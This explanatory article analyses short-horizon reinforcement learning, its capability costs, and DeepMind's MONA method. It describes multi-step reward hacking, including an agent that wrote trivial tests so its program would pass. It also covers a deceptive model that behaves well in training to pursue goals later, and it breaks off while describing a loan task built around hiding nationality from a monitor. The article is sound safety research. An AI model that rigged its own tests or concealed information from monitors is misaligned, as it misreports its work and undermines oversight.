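# What short-horizon training costs AI systems on long tasks

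## What does it mean to train an AI system with a short horizon?

Myopic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which each action earns credit only for the reward that immediately follows it. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ordinarily, the procedure also credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps later, which teaches the system to prepare, or to accept a small loss now for a larger gain. Some AI safety researchers propose removing this credit for later rewards because it can also teach a system to carry out long plans that nobody approved. But the system then misses any ability it could only have learned from delayed rewards, which matters in research and engineering, where much of the work brings benefits only later.

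### Steps, rewards and returns

The system being trained is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. A step is one action by the agent, and it ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds. For a model that repairs software, a step might be one terminal command and the output that follows. An episode is one complete run of a task, from start to reset. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training means changing that policy.

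A single step can be very long. The definition above follows Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a safer kind of short-horizon training, and it sets no limit on how much the agent writes before the environment responds. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, puts one worked answer to a hard competition math problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one). The DeepMind definition counts that whole answer as one step, while Zhang models it as thousands of actions, one for each token. The term "one-step training" is therefore ambiguous unless the step size is stated, and a model that reasons for pages within one step has plenty of room to plan.

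Now suppose an agent has two steps to fix a faulty program. It can patch the program immediately, or it can first write tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Patching immediately earns a reward of 3 in the first step but only 1 in the second, because the quick fix breaks something else. Writing tests first earns 0 and then 10, because the tests lead the agent to the real fault. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it is 4 for patching immediately and 10 for writing tests first.

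Most training methods shrink later rewards a little by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The action value is the expected total discounted reward from taking a given action in a given situation. In the example, the patch has an action value of 3 + γ and the tests have an action value of 10γ.

| Discount factor γ | Patch first | Tests first | Better action |
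|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | tests |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 9 | tests |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | tests |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2 | patch |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | patch |

The two values are equal when 3 + γ = 10γ, which gives γ = 1/3. An agent trained with γ below 1/3 will patch.

### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks, in each situation, for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the rewards expected afterwards:

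$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a$ is the action under consideration, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways in which the rest of the episode might go. The myopic objective keeps the first term and drops everything else:

$$r(s_i, a)$$

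This amounts to setting γ to 0. The myopic agent compares 3 with 0, patches, and ends the episode with 4 instead of 10. If the patch gave 3 and then 8, it would be the right choice over both steps, and the myopic agent would do as well as any other. Myopia lowers the total reward only when the action with the highest immediate reward is not the best one over the whole episode.

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps of reward that training credits to an action. It can range from one step in myopic training to the whole episode in ordinary training. A horizon excludes rewards beyond the cut-off, whereas a discount factor reduces their weight gradually. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, but with a horizon of ten steps it has none.

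The objective alone does not explain how an agent learns that tests are worth writing, because the agent is not given the action values. Many methods estimate them with a second learned model, the critic. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an actor selects actions and the critic estimates how good they were, then sends back an error signal that the actor uses to improve. In the example, suppose that the agent has mostly patched, so the critic expects a return of about 4 from the starting position, and that a few lucky runs have taught the critic that a program with good tests is worth 10. When the agent writes tests, it receives no immediate reward, but the error signal is the reward of 0, plus the 10 expected from the tested program, minus the 4 expected at the start, or +6 (taking γ as 1). Training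 therefore makes test-writing more likely. Before those lucky runs, the critic would have valued the tested program at about 0, and the signal for writing tests would have been −4. Credit therefore takes several episodes to spread from the second step back to the first.

Under the myopic objective, the later benefit of writing tests is never credited to the step where the agent writes them. Writing tests earns an immediate reward of 0, while the agent usually collects 3, so the training signal for writing tests is −3. The agent therefore learns to write tests less often, however many episodes it plays.

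### Who gets the credit

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward, is harder in long tasks than in a two-step one. Zhang reports that language-model agents that browse the web or write code commonly run for 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up that averages about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Often the only reward is an outcome reward, a score for the final result. The simplest methods give every turn the same credit. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) identifies two errors that follow: training reinforces useless actions in successful runs, and it suppresses useful actions in runs that failed for some other reason. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3, which causes dozens of correct turns after it to receive the same penalty.

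A myopic learner avoids errors in assigning credit across turns, because each of its rewards belongs to one step. Estimates of what short-horizon training loses should therefore compare it with long-horizon training as it works in practice, where credit is spread imprecisely over many turns. But a myopic learner needs a reward at every step. If a 64-turn task gives a reward only at the end, the first 63 turns earn nothing whatever the agent does, so myopic training teaches it nothing about how to act in them. Researchers have therefore looked for substitute signals. The best known is approval, an overseer's forward-looking rating of each action, made without seeing what the action led to.

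When developers trained earlier chat assistants on human preferences, each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalises this one-step training as a decision problem with a horizon of one. The survey contrasts it with agentic reinforcement learning, in which a model acts over many steps with tools and training adds up the rewards along the way.

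### Long tasks, long training horizons and long METR horizons

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers use "long-horizon" to mean several unrelated things. They apply the term only to tasks, and define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires, whoever attempts it. They distinguish this from context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because an agent with a short context can complete a very long task if the software around it keeps summarising.

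Task length is therefore independent of the optimisation horizon. A developer can train an agent on the 64-turn repair job with a horizon of 64 turns or one turn. The episodes look the same from outside, and the two setups differ only in how far back the training procedure carries each reward.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. This horizon measures the model's ability, not how its developer trained it. A model trained with a short optimisation horizon could, at least in principle, have a long METR horizon, and an agent that receives credit over hundreds of steps can still fail at a task that would take a person an afternoon. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes longer tasks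 inside better supporting software, so part of any rise in the METR horizon may have nothing to do with training.

Developers can also shorten the horizon without changing the training procedure, by giving each copy of a model only a short task and then combining the results. The term "short-horizon system" covers these systems as well as systems trained with a short horizon.

### Why anyone would accept a cost

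In a variant of the example, the tests that the agent writes decide its second reward. The agent can write demanding tests and then repair the program, or it can write tests so easy that almost any code passes. Both routes earn rewards of 0 and then 10, but the second takes less work. Training that credits the 10 to the first step reinforces whichever route the agent happened to try, because the rewards are the same for good preparation and for rigged tests.

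This is multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward through a sequence of steps that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that at least two of the steps were jointly necessary for the high return and neither was sufficient alone. In their version of the test-writing task, a language model with ordinary training did learn to write correct but trivial tests.

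The usual remedy is to change the reward, which works only as long as somebody can notice the trick. In myopic training, the second reward never reaches the first step, so an agent gains nothing at the first step by making the tests easy, whether or not the overseer recognises easy tests as a trick. Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. At any given step, an agent with ordinary training has a control incentive on every situation and reward from that step to the end of the episode. With their method, the incentive covers only the present situation and the present reward, including the overseer's approval.

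Farquhar and colleagues point out several limits of the theorem. At the second step, the agent can still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answer to each, because this hack takes only one step and is rewarded immediately. It can also try to mislead the person who rates the step. The theorem fully separates the present choice from later rewards only when the horizon is exactly one. Once training credits even a few steps ahead, rewards beyond the cut-off influence what the agent will do at those steps, and through them its present choice, though Farquhar and colleagues expect the effect to be milder than in ordinary training.

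A second safety argument concerns deception. An AI system that behaves well during training so that it can act on other goals later is giving up something now for a later gain. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a co-author illustrate this with a button that gives a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that doesn't press the button is making the same sort of trade as a deceptive one, so they want an agent that reliably presses it. Pressing it looks imprudent but is the safe behaviour, because an agent that never gives up present reward for future reward has no reason to deceive in this way.

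However, Hubinger distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, or short-sighted thinking, and holds that the first may lead to the second but does not guarantee it. Language models learn from human text before any reinforcement learning begins, and that text is full of people who make plans and keep to them. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained only to predict the next token already produce coherent paragraphs, and that a model with an instilled "character" might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Even a model that cares only about the present can act otherwise when it is unsure which time step it is in. If pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after time step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that point will not press it. This is mildly good for capability, since a model may have foresight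 that myopic training did not supply. For safety, it means that myopic training removes one source of unapproved plans but leaves others in place.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their short-horizon training method on the AI systems of the day, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies humans could not follow. Its drawback is that it filters out strategies the overseer cannot understand, including excellent ones.

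### Three costs under one name

"Capability cost" can mean that the agent collects less measured reward, as in the patch-or-tests example, where it collects 4 instead of 10. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this happens "almost by definition", since only ordinary training aims to maximize total reward. This is the easiest of the costs to observe because the training run records the reward.

The developer wanted a working program, though, and a lower score does not always mean a worse program. If the far-sighted agent earned its 10 with honest tests, the myopic agent's program is worse by about as much as its score. If it earned the 10 with rigged tests, its program is still broken, and the myopic agent's quick patch may have served the user better. In the DeepMind test-writing experiment, the agent with myopic training collected less measured reward than its rival but did better on separate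 tests that the researchers had kept back. Comparing training scores alone would have wrongly suggested that myopic training made the agent perform worse.

The remaining cost is the money spent on supervision. A developer can often recover the full 10 by having a person look at the program, see that it needs tests and reward the agent for writing them. One such judgement costs little. But if a rater spends a minute on each turn of a 64-turn repair job, one episode takes about an hour of that person's time, and 10,000 episodes take more than 10,000 hours. Ordinary training could have used just an automatic check at the end of each run. An AI rater would replace most of those hours with computing. A developer who reports that short-horizon training lost nothing in performance may therefore have spent more on supervision instead, and the claim means little without that cost.

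## What does an agent that ignores the future fail to do?

Much of the useful work in a long project earns no immediate reward. Examples include writing tests before repairing a program, building tools, running diagnostic experiments that fix nothing, and trying methods that will probably fail. A myopic agent has no reason to learn to do this work unless training rewards it immediately.

The size of the loss at a given step depends on two differences. Let $a_m$ be the action with the highest immediate reward $r$, let $a^*$ be the best action over the whole task, and let $F$ be the reward to expect after the step if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Then:

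$$\text{loss} = \big[F(a^*) - F(a_m)\big] - \big[r(a_m) - r(a^*)\big]$$

For the patch and the tests, this gives (10 − 1) − (3 − 0) = 6. Myopic training uses only the second bracket. If both actions lead to the same future, the first bracket is zero and the myopic choice is also the best.

### Investment

Suppose an agent has 40 experiments to run, and each needs an hour of manual set-up. A script that cuts the set-up to ten minutes would take six hours to write and save more than 33 hours of set-up over the project. But writing the script finishes no experiments, so an agent rewarded for finished experiments does all 40 set-ups by hand. A slightly longer horizon doesn't help either. The script saves 50 minutes per experiment and recovers the six hours only at the eighth, so an agent whose training looks seven experiments ahead will still learn to skip it.

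Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, is even harder to reward. Automatic tests of the program's behaviour give the same result before and after. The benefit is that later changes take less time. Long-horizon training can in principle credit the refactoring for this, but the benefit is spread over many changes, and a single score at the end does little to show that the refactoring produced it.

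### Gathering information

A service has crashed, and there are three equally likely causes. The agent has two steps and gets a reward of 1 if it gets the service running. At each step it can guess a repair or read the error log, which earns no reward but reveals the cause. Guessing twice works with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Reading the log and then repairing always works. Myopic training teaches the agent to guess, because guessing has an expected immediate reward of 1/3 and reading the log has an immediate reward of 0.

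Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observe that chat assistants often answer an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning. They suspect this happens because annotators rank possible next replies without seeing where the conversation goes, so a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning wrongly can look better than a clarifying question. In their alternative, the annotator answers the question and sees the assistant's next reply before ranking the options, which extends the horizon from one turn to two.

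They trained three small language models each way and tested them on 1,960 short factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The two-turn labels raised F1, a measure that rewards finding the right answers and penalises wrong ones, by a modest 4–5%. Both the users and the annotators were simulated. A wrong guess on these questions also does little harm, whereas an engineer who misreads a specification can lose a week. An annotator could think ahead and rank a clarifying question highly without seeing the next turn, which is the idea behind approval.

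### Exploration

A laboratory has a purification method that yields a reward of 1 per round. An untried method would yield 3 in every round with probability 0.25 and 0 in every round otherwise, and one trial would show which.

Suppose an agent has ten rounds and two methods to choose from. The known method gives a reward of 1 each round, and the new method has a 25% chance of giving 3 every round and otherwise always gives 0. Trying the new method gives 0.75 on average in that round, so a myopic learner never tries it and collects 10 in total. A learner that tries the new method once and then uses whichever is better averages 0.75 in the first round and (0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 1) = 1.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.25. Three times out of four this learner ends with 9, slightly less than the myopic one, and one time out of four it ends with 30.

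With $n$ rounds left, the trial strategy has an expected value of 0.75 + 1.5(n − 1), compared with $n$ for not trying, so a trial is worthwhile if at least two rounds are left. More generally, a trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/(2n + 1).

| Rounds left | Keep the known method | Try the new one once | Smallest chance of success that justifies a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 in 3 |
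| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 in 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.75 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.25 | 1 in 21 |

A horizon of two steps would therefore recover the entire gain in this example, since it is enough to make the learner try the new method in the first round. If the chance of success were 0.1, the learner would need a horizon of five. Most research ideas fail, and an idea that is less likely to succeed needs a longer horizon to justify testing it.

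Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested what happens when training rewards exploration that helps only on a later attempt. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on text versions of three tasks: Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper, and a simulated shopping website. Ordinary training rewarded each attempt separately. It still credited actions for later rewards within the attempt, so the ordinary agent was not myopic. The alternative gave the agent up to three attempts in a row at the same task, let it write notes between them, and credited earlier attempts with part of the reward from later ones. The table compares this method with the strongest ordinary one by the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three.

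| Task | Ordinary training, one attempt | Ordinary training, three attempts | Training across attempts, one attempt | Training across attempts, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and shopping, the agent trained across attempts did worse at first and much better by the third attempt, as in the purification example. The gap overstates the effect of the horizon, because this agent had also practised writing and using notes, and the ordinary one had not. But a separate test varied only how much of the later reward was credited to earlier attempts. MineSweeper did best when later reward had a weight of 0.9, while the other two tasks did best around 0.6. The MineSweeper board hides most of the information the player needs, so it makes sense that this task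 gained most from extra credit for exploring. Training across attempts took about twice as long as ordinary training, because the attempts could not run in parallel.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each batch of raw data it deletes, because storage costs money. After ten batches, a reviewer asks for a reanalysis, which is impossible if even one batch is missing, and the agent loses 25 if it can't be done. An agent that deleted everything ends with −15, and one that deleted nothing ends with 0. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives a general version of this example, in which each greedy action earns 1 but any greedy action triggers a penalty at the end, just outside the training horizon. The penalty, and therefore the loss, can be arbitrarily large.

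Another proof shows that a learner trained on extracts of recorded data can be unable to tell a good early choice from a bad one. Suppose a biologist chooses between two cell lines on day one, and their readings are identical for weeks until, on the last day, one line turns out to be contaminated. If the learner trains only on extracts that omit both the first and last days, the records of good and bad choices look the same to it, and neither more extracts like these nor a better algorithm will help. The proofs use small invented worlds, so they establish that such losses can happen but not how often they do. Early commitments with late consequences are common in engineering, though, as in the choice of a database layout.

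### When the greedy choice is good enough

An engineer wants to pick ten tests out of hundreds to run as much of a program's code as possible. Each test adds less as the set grows, because the tests already chosen cover some of the same lines. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, which means that adding an item to a set never gains more than adding it to a subset of that set.

Under this condition, picking the test that adds the most new lines each time works well. Adding the best possible set of $k$ tests to the current set would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best coverage. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those tests must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy pick does at least as well, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. When k is 10, at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the gap remains after ten picks, so greedy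 selection reaches at least 65% of the best coverage. The guarantee stays above 63% for any number of picks.

Investment breaks the condition because it makes a later action more valuable rather than less. A repair, for example, is worth more once good tests exist. The guarantee also assumes that no choice rules out a later one, but deleting the data rules out any later choice that needs them.

A learner that never explores on purpose can still succeed at some tasks. Computer scientists study this with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The greedy learner always takes the option that looks best on the data so far. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when it succeeds for problems with finitely many possible payoff patterns. It can get stuck forever on an inferior option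 if there is a "decoy", a possible state of the world in which that option would be the best one and would have the same average payoff as it really has. In the purification example, suppose the new method really pays 3. The world in which it pays 0 is then a decoy, because the known method would be best there and pays 1 in both worlds, so using it doesn't reveal which world is real.

Without decoys, the greedy learner's shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. A simple case is a pair of options whose payoffs add up to a known total, since learning about one tells the learner about the other. Varied contexts can also provide the data that a learner would otherwise have to explore to get. If a clinic sees many different kinds of patient, and the effect of each treatment depends on patients' characteristics in a simple (linear) way, treating each patient as well as possible produces data on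 every treatment. Slivkins and colleagues find that such cases are exceptions. When the same choice recurs without a changing context, greedy learning fails on almost all instances of the standard problem types they examined. Failure here means that the learner has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck. They also show that wherever greedy learning succeeds, almost any sensible algorithm would too.

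Results from video games seem at first to favor short-sighted agents. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) computed the exact value of every action in 155 game environments where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In 104 of them, an agent would play optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it played at random afterwards. PPO, a standard training algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

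The effective horizon builds on this. It is defined using a planner that tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, finishes the game with random moves $m$ times after each sequence, and averages the scores. If there are $A$ possible actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ at which the planner finds the best policy at least half the time. With three actions, one step of lookahead and 81 random games per action give $1 + \log_3 81 = 5$. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Across the 155 environments, its rank correlation with the amount of training PPO needed was 0.81, far higher than for most earlier measures and above the 0.69 of the best one.

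An agent in these games still has to take later rewards into account. The random games run to the end, and their scores include everything earned on the way. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which every correct action earns a point but the points arrive only at the end. The effective horizon stays short because a correct action raises the final score even when the play after it is random. A myopic agent would learn nothing in that game before the last step, as in the 64-turn repair job. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent in these games can often do without careful planning if it has a rough estimate of the future. The games lasted only 10 to 200 steps and had no chance events.

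### When a shorter horizon improves learning

Planning less far ahead sometimes produces better long-run results. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from data how their environment works and then plan with that estimate. They generated 1,000 random environments with ten situations and two actions each, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. They judged the results using the true discount factor of 0.99, but the planner did best, on average, when it planned with a discount factor no higher than about 0.65. The best value rose as the amount of data increased.

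The explanation is overfitting, which means treating accidents in a small sample as real patterns. With a discount factor of 0 and known rewards, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about the effects of its actions. The number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor, reaching at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in an environment of this size. With little data, a planner that chooses among many policies is more likely to pick one that looks good only by luck.

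They found the same pattern in a planner that simulates possible futures in a game with too many situations to examine them all. They let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before each move. An intermediate depth always did best, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations. So a shorter horizon works better when data are scarce, but a horizon of one step was not the best in these experiments.

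Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, a title that is easy to misread. They trained simulated robots on fixed recordings, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. The four tasks were getting a humanoid robot through a long maze, moving many cubes in sequence, and solving two button puzzles. The recordings ranged from one million to one billion steps, up to 1,000 times the usual size. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely on the cube task. The researchers also tried one method with a network 35 times larger, but that was not enough.

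They trace much of the failure to the way critics learn. Temporal-difference learning, the usual method, trains the value estimate at each step towards the reward plus the estimate at the next step. An error near the end of the task therefore passes backwards and picks up further errors on the way. They checked this on a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose correctly between two actions hundreds or thousands of times in a row and a mistake sends it back to the start. One version of the critic used one real reward before relying on an estimate, and another used 64. In a lock with 4,096 positions, using 64 rewards shortens the chain of estimates from about 4,096 links to about 64. The 64-step version performed much better on longer locks.

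Similar changes helped the robots. Adding up several real rewards improved results on many tasks, and so did splitting the controller into one part that sets a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it. The paper's own method, SHARSA, does both. It was the only method to achieve more than trivial success on all four tasks, though it did not score perfectly on all of them.

"Horizon reduction" here means fewer links between an action and its distant result, but the distant result still counts. A critic that adds up 64 real rewards and an estimate of later rewards is not myopic, so the results don't directly support training on immediate reward alone. They do show that long-horizon training has errors of its own, so a developer who gives it up loses less than the theoretical optimum suggests. This difference may shrink as long-horizon methods improve. *Transitive RL* (2025) proposes learning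 the value of a long route by joining two routes of half the length, which would cut 4,096 links to about 12 rounds of joining. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) lets the learner choose how far to look in each situation, which beat fixed horizons across 50 simulated tasks.

### Which tasks lose most

Without some knowledge of the task, nobody can guarantee that an agent that ignores the future will lose little reward. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward that an agent with a perfect model loses by planning with a shorter horizon. For an agent that counts only immediate reward, judged at a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 99 times the largest reward available in one step. This guarantees little, because no agent can earn more than 100 times that reward in total. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That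 Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* derives tighter bounds from the structure of a task, some based on the rewards alone, some on how actions change the situation, and some on how the two interact.

The cases above suggest that the loss is large when an early action that takes little effort changes the value of many later ones, when the agent can learn something only by giving up immediate reward, or when a choice is hard to reverse. In the first case, the loss grows with the number of later uses, so a script for 40 experiments is worth far more than a script for eight. An agent that sorts 500 unrelated bug reports loses almost nothing by ignoring the future, because how it handles one report has no effect on the next. An agent that moves a company's records to a new database over three months could lose most of the project's value through one bad layout decision in the first week.

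The loss from myopia also depends on how the developer divides the work into steps. If one step includes both reading the log and repairing the service, the reward for the repair arrives in that same step, so a myopic agent can learn to read the log. Longer steps therefore reduce the loss, but they also give the agent more room to plan within a step.

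## Can an overseer's judgement replace learned foresight?

In principle, an overseer's judgement can replace learned foresight without loss. The myopic agent in the patch-or-tests example chose badly because it compared only the immediate rewards. If an overseer instead scores each action by its true action value, patching scores 4 and writing tests scores 10. An agent that picks the higher score then writes the tests and ends with 10, even though it never looks past the present step.

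This works for a task of any length. If the agent picks the action with the highest true action value at every step, it loses no value at any step, so it ends with the best total that was possible from the start. The foresight comes from the overseer's scores instead of from training on later rewards, so how much capability is lost depends on how good the scores are and how much work it takes to produce them.

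### How wrong the overseer can be

Let $Q(a)$ be the true value of an action, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and let $\hat{Q}(a)$ be the overseer's score. Suppose the score is never off by more than $e$. The agent takes the action with the highest score, $a'$, while the best action is $a^*$. Then:

$$Q(a') \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(a') - e \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(a^*) - e \;\ge\; Q(a^*) - 2e$$

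The limit on the errors gives the two outer inequalities, and the middle one holds because $a'$ has the highest score. A single choice therefore loses at most $2e$. The loss reaches $2e$ only if the overseer overrates the chosen action by $e$ and underrates the best one by $e$.

Losses at successive steps add up. If the best possible total is 100 and the first choice loses 2, the best total still possible is 98, and the next choice can lower that by at most another $2e$. Over $H$ steps, the agent loses at most $2eH$.

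An overseer's errors never change the agent's choice if they are all smaller than half the gap between the best action and the next best. In the patch-or-tests example, patching has a true value of 4 and writing tests has a true value of 10. If every error is smaller than 3, patching scores below 7 and tests score above 7, so the agent always writes the tests. Errors that are the same for every action don't matter either, so an overseer who overrates everything by 50 produces the same behaviour as a perfect one.

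Longer tasks require more accurate scores from the overseer. If a task is worth 10 and the developer wants a guarantee that the agent loses no more than 1, the scores must be within 0.25 of the truth when the task has two steps and within 0.005 when it has 100.

The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible error at every step. Many mistakes lead to much smaller losses. A commenter on the blog post announcing Farquhar and colleagues' method imagines an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", which is the wrong link. At the next step the overseer sees the menu page and approves going back, then approves a click on "Book". The agent has wasted two steps but still books the table. Losses get close to $2eH$ when the overseer repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, or when the agent can't undo a mistake.

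### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each situation, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward from the environment at this step, and $r^A$ is the approval, which covers the prospects for the rest of the task. Training credits the action with only these two terms.

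In the crashed-service example, an overseer who knows that the error log reveals the cause can give an approval of 1 for reading it. Guessing a repair scores only 2/3 in total, so the myopic agent learns to read the log.

The method requires little new engineering. Developers can record complete runs as usual, split them into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training algorithm on the steps.

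The overseer may be a person, a language model or an organisation. The agent may justify its action before the overseer scores it. Farquhar and colleagues would allow a forecasting exercise, or thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences of one action, because the scoring happens during training and can be slow. They exclude only the action's real outcome, because approval based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking.

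An overseer who estimates the value of an action has to assume something about who will do the rest of the task. The cautious option is for overseers to estimate how well they would finish it themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on accurate estimates of this kind does at least as well as the overseer would. It can still fall far short of the best possible result. Suppose an overseer always writes tests first but uses them poorly, and so ends with 2. If this overseer were to finish the task, writing tests would be worth 2 and patching would be worth 4. The agent therefore patches and gets 4, which is better than the overseer's result but much worse than the 10 the agent could have earned from the tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the overseer should often assume the agent will carry on, and judge the action on that basis. This is slightly less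 safe but less restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have carried out.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A developer can also let training credit some later rewards and rely on approval only for what lies beyond. If $M$ is the number of steps whose rewards count, starting with the present one, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

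Setting $M$ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting $M$ to the episode length gives ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger $M$ usually produces a more capable agent, because the overseer has less to predict, but it also gives the agent more opportunity for multi-step reward hacking.

The word "usually" is needed because Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample. In it, an agent without any approval chooses between two paths, each of which runs for three steps with no further choices. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and the lower path gives −1, 10 and −100.

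| Optimisation horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | −1 | upper |
| 2 steps | −9 | 9 | lower |
| 3 steps | 91 | −91 | upper |

The two-step agent does much worse than the one-step agent. This is because the first reward happens to favour the same choice as the last one, which a developer can't count on. A developer also can't assume that every extra step of horizon recovers some of the lost capability. Farquhar and colleagues found no set of assumptions about tasks that they were happy with and that would have let them prove that it does.

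### Tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two language-model tasks and one small grid game. For the language-model tasks, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same reward at each step. The two training procedures differed only in whether the reward from the second step also counted towards the first. The researchers added no separate approval score, because the reward for the first step already measured something that was useful only later.

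In the test-writing task, the agent first writes ten tests for a small programming problem, and a fixed copy of the model scores them for correctness. The agent then writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The test-writing reward has a tenth of the weight of the program reward. The researchers repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, which varied the order of the problems and other chance factors.

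When asked for a function to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged and passed those tests. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It also did better overall on the researchers' own tests, of which there were ten to twenty per problem.

A hypothetical example shows why the same rewards had opposite effects. Suppose that varied tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and that writing trivial tests raises the share of tests the program passes from 0.7 to 1. If test-writing has a weight of 0.1, the ordinary agent loses 0.01 in reward at the first step by writing trivial tests and gains 0.3 at the second. The MONA agent's training at the first step includes only the loss of 0.01, so a slightly higher score for varied tests is enough to teach it to write them.

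In 2025, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, where this preference came from. Ten trivial tests can all be correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would not mark them down. Lindner thought that the rating model probably favoured more thorough tests, although it was told to judge only correctness. He regarded this as a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment supports the idea that a weak overseer can be good enough if it tends to favour better work.

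The task was also artificial, which limits what it can show about capability. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Both agents were therefore largely recovering a skill the model already had, whereas the worry about short-horizon training is that the agent will fail to learn skills it lacks.

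In the other language-model task, the agent reviews invented loan applications. It first writes a summary for a later decision-maker, and a monitoring model penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality. The agent then sees only its summary and decides whether to accept or reject the application. By design, nationality always predicts the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that uses nationality can average 1.

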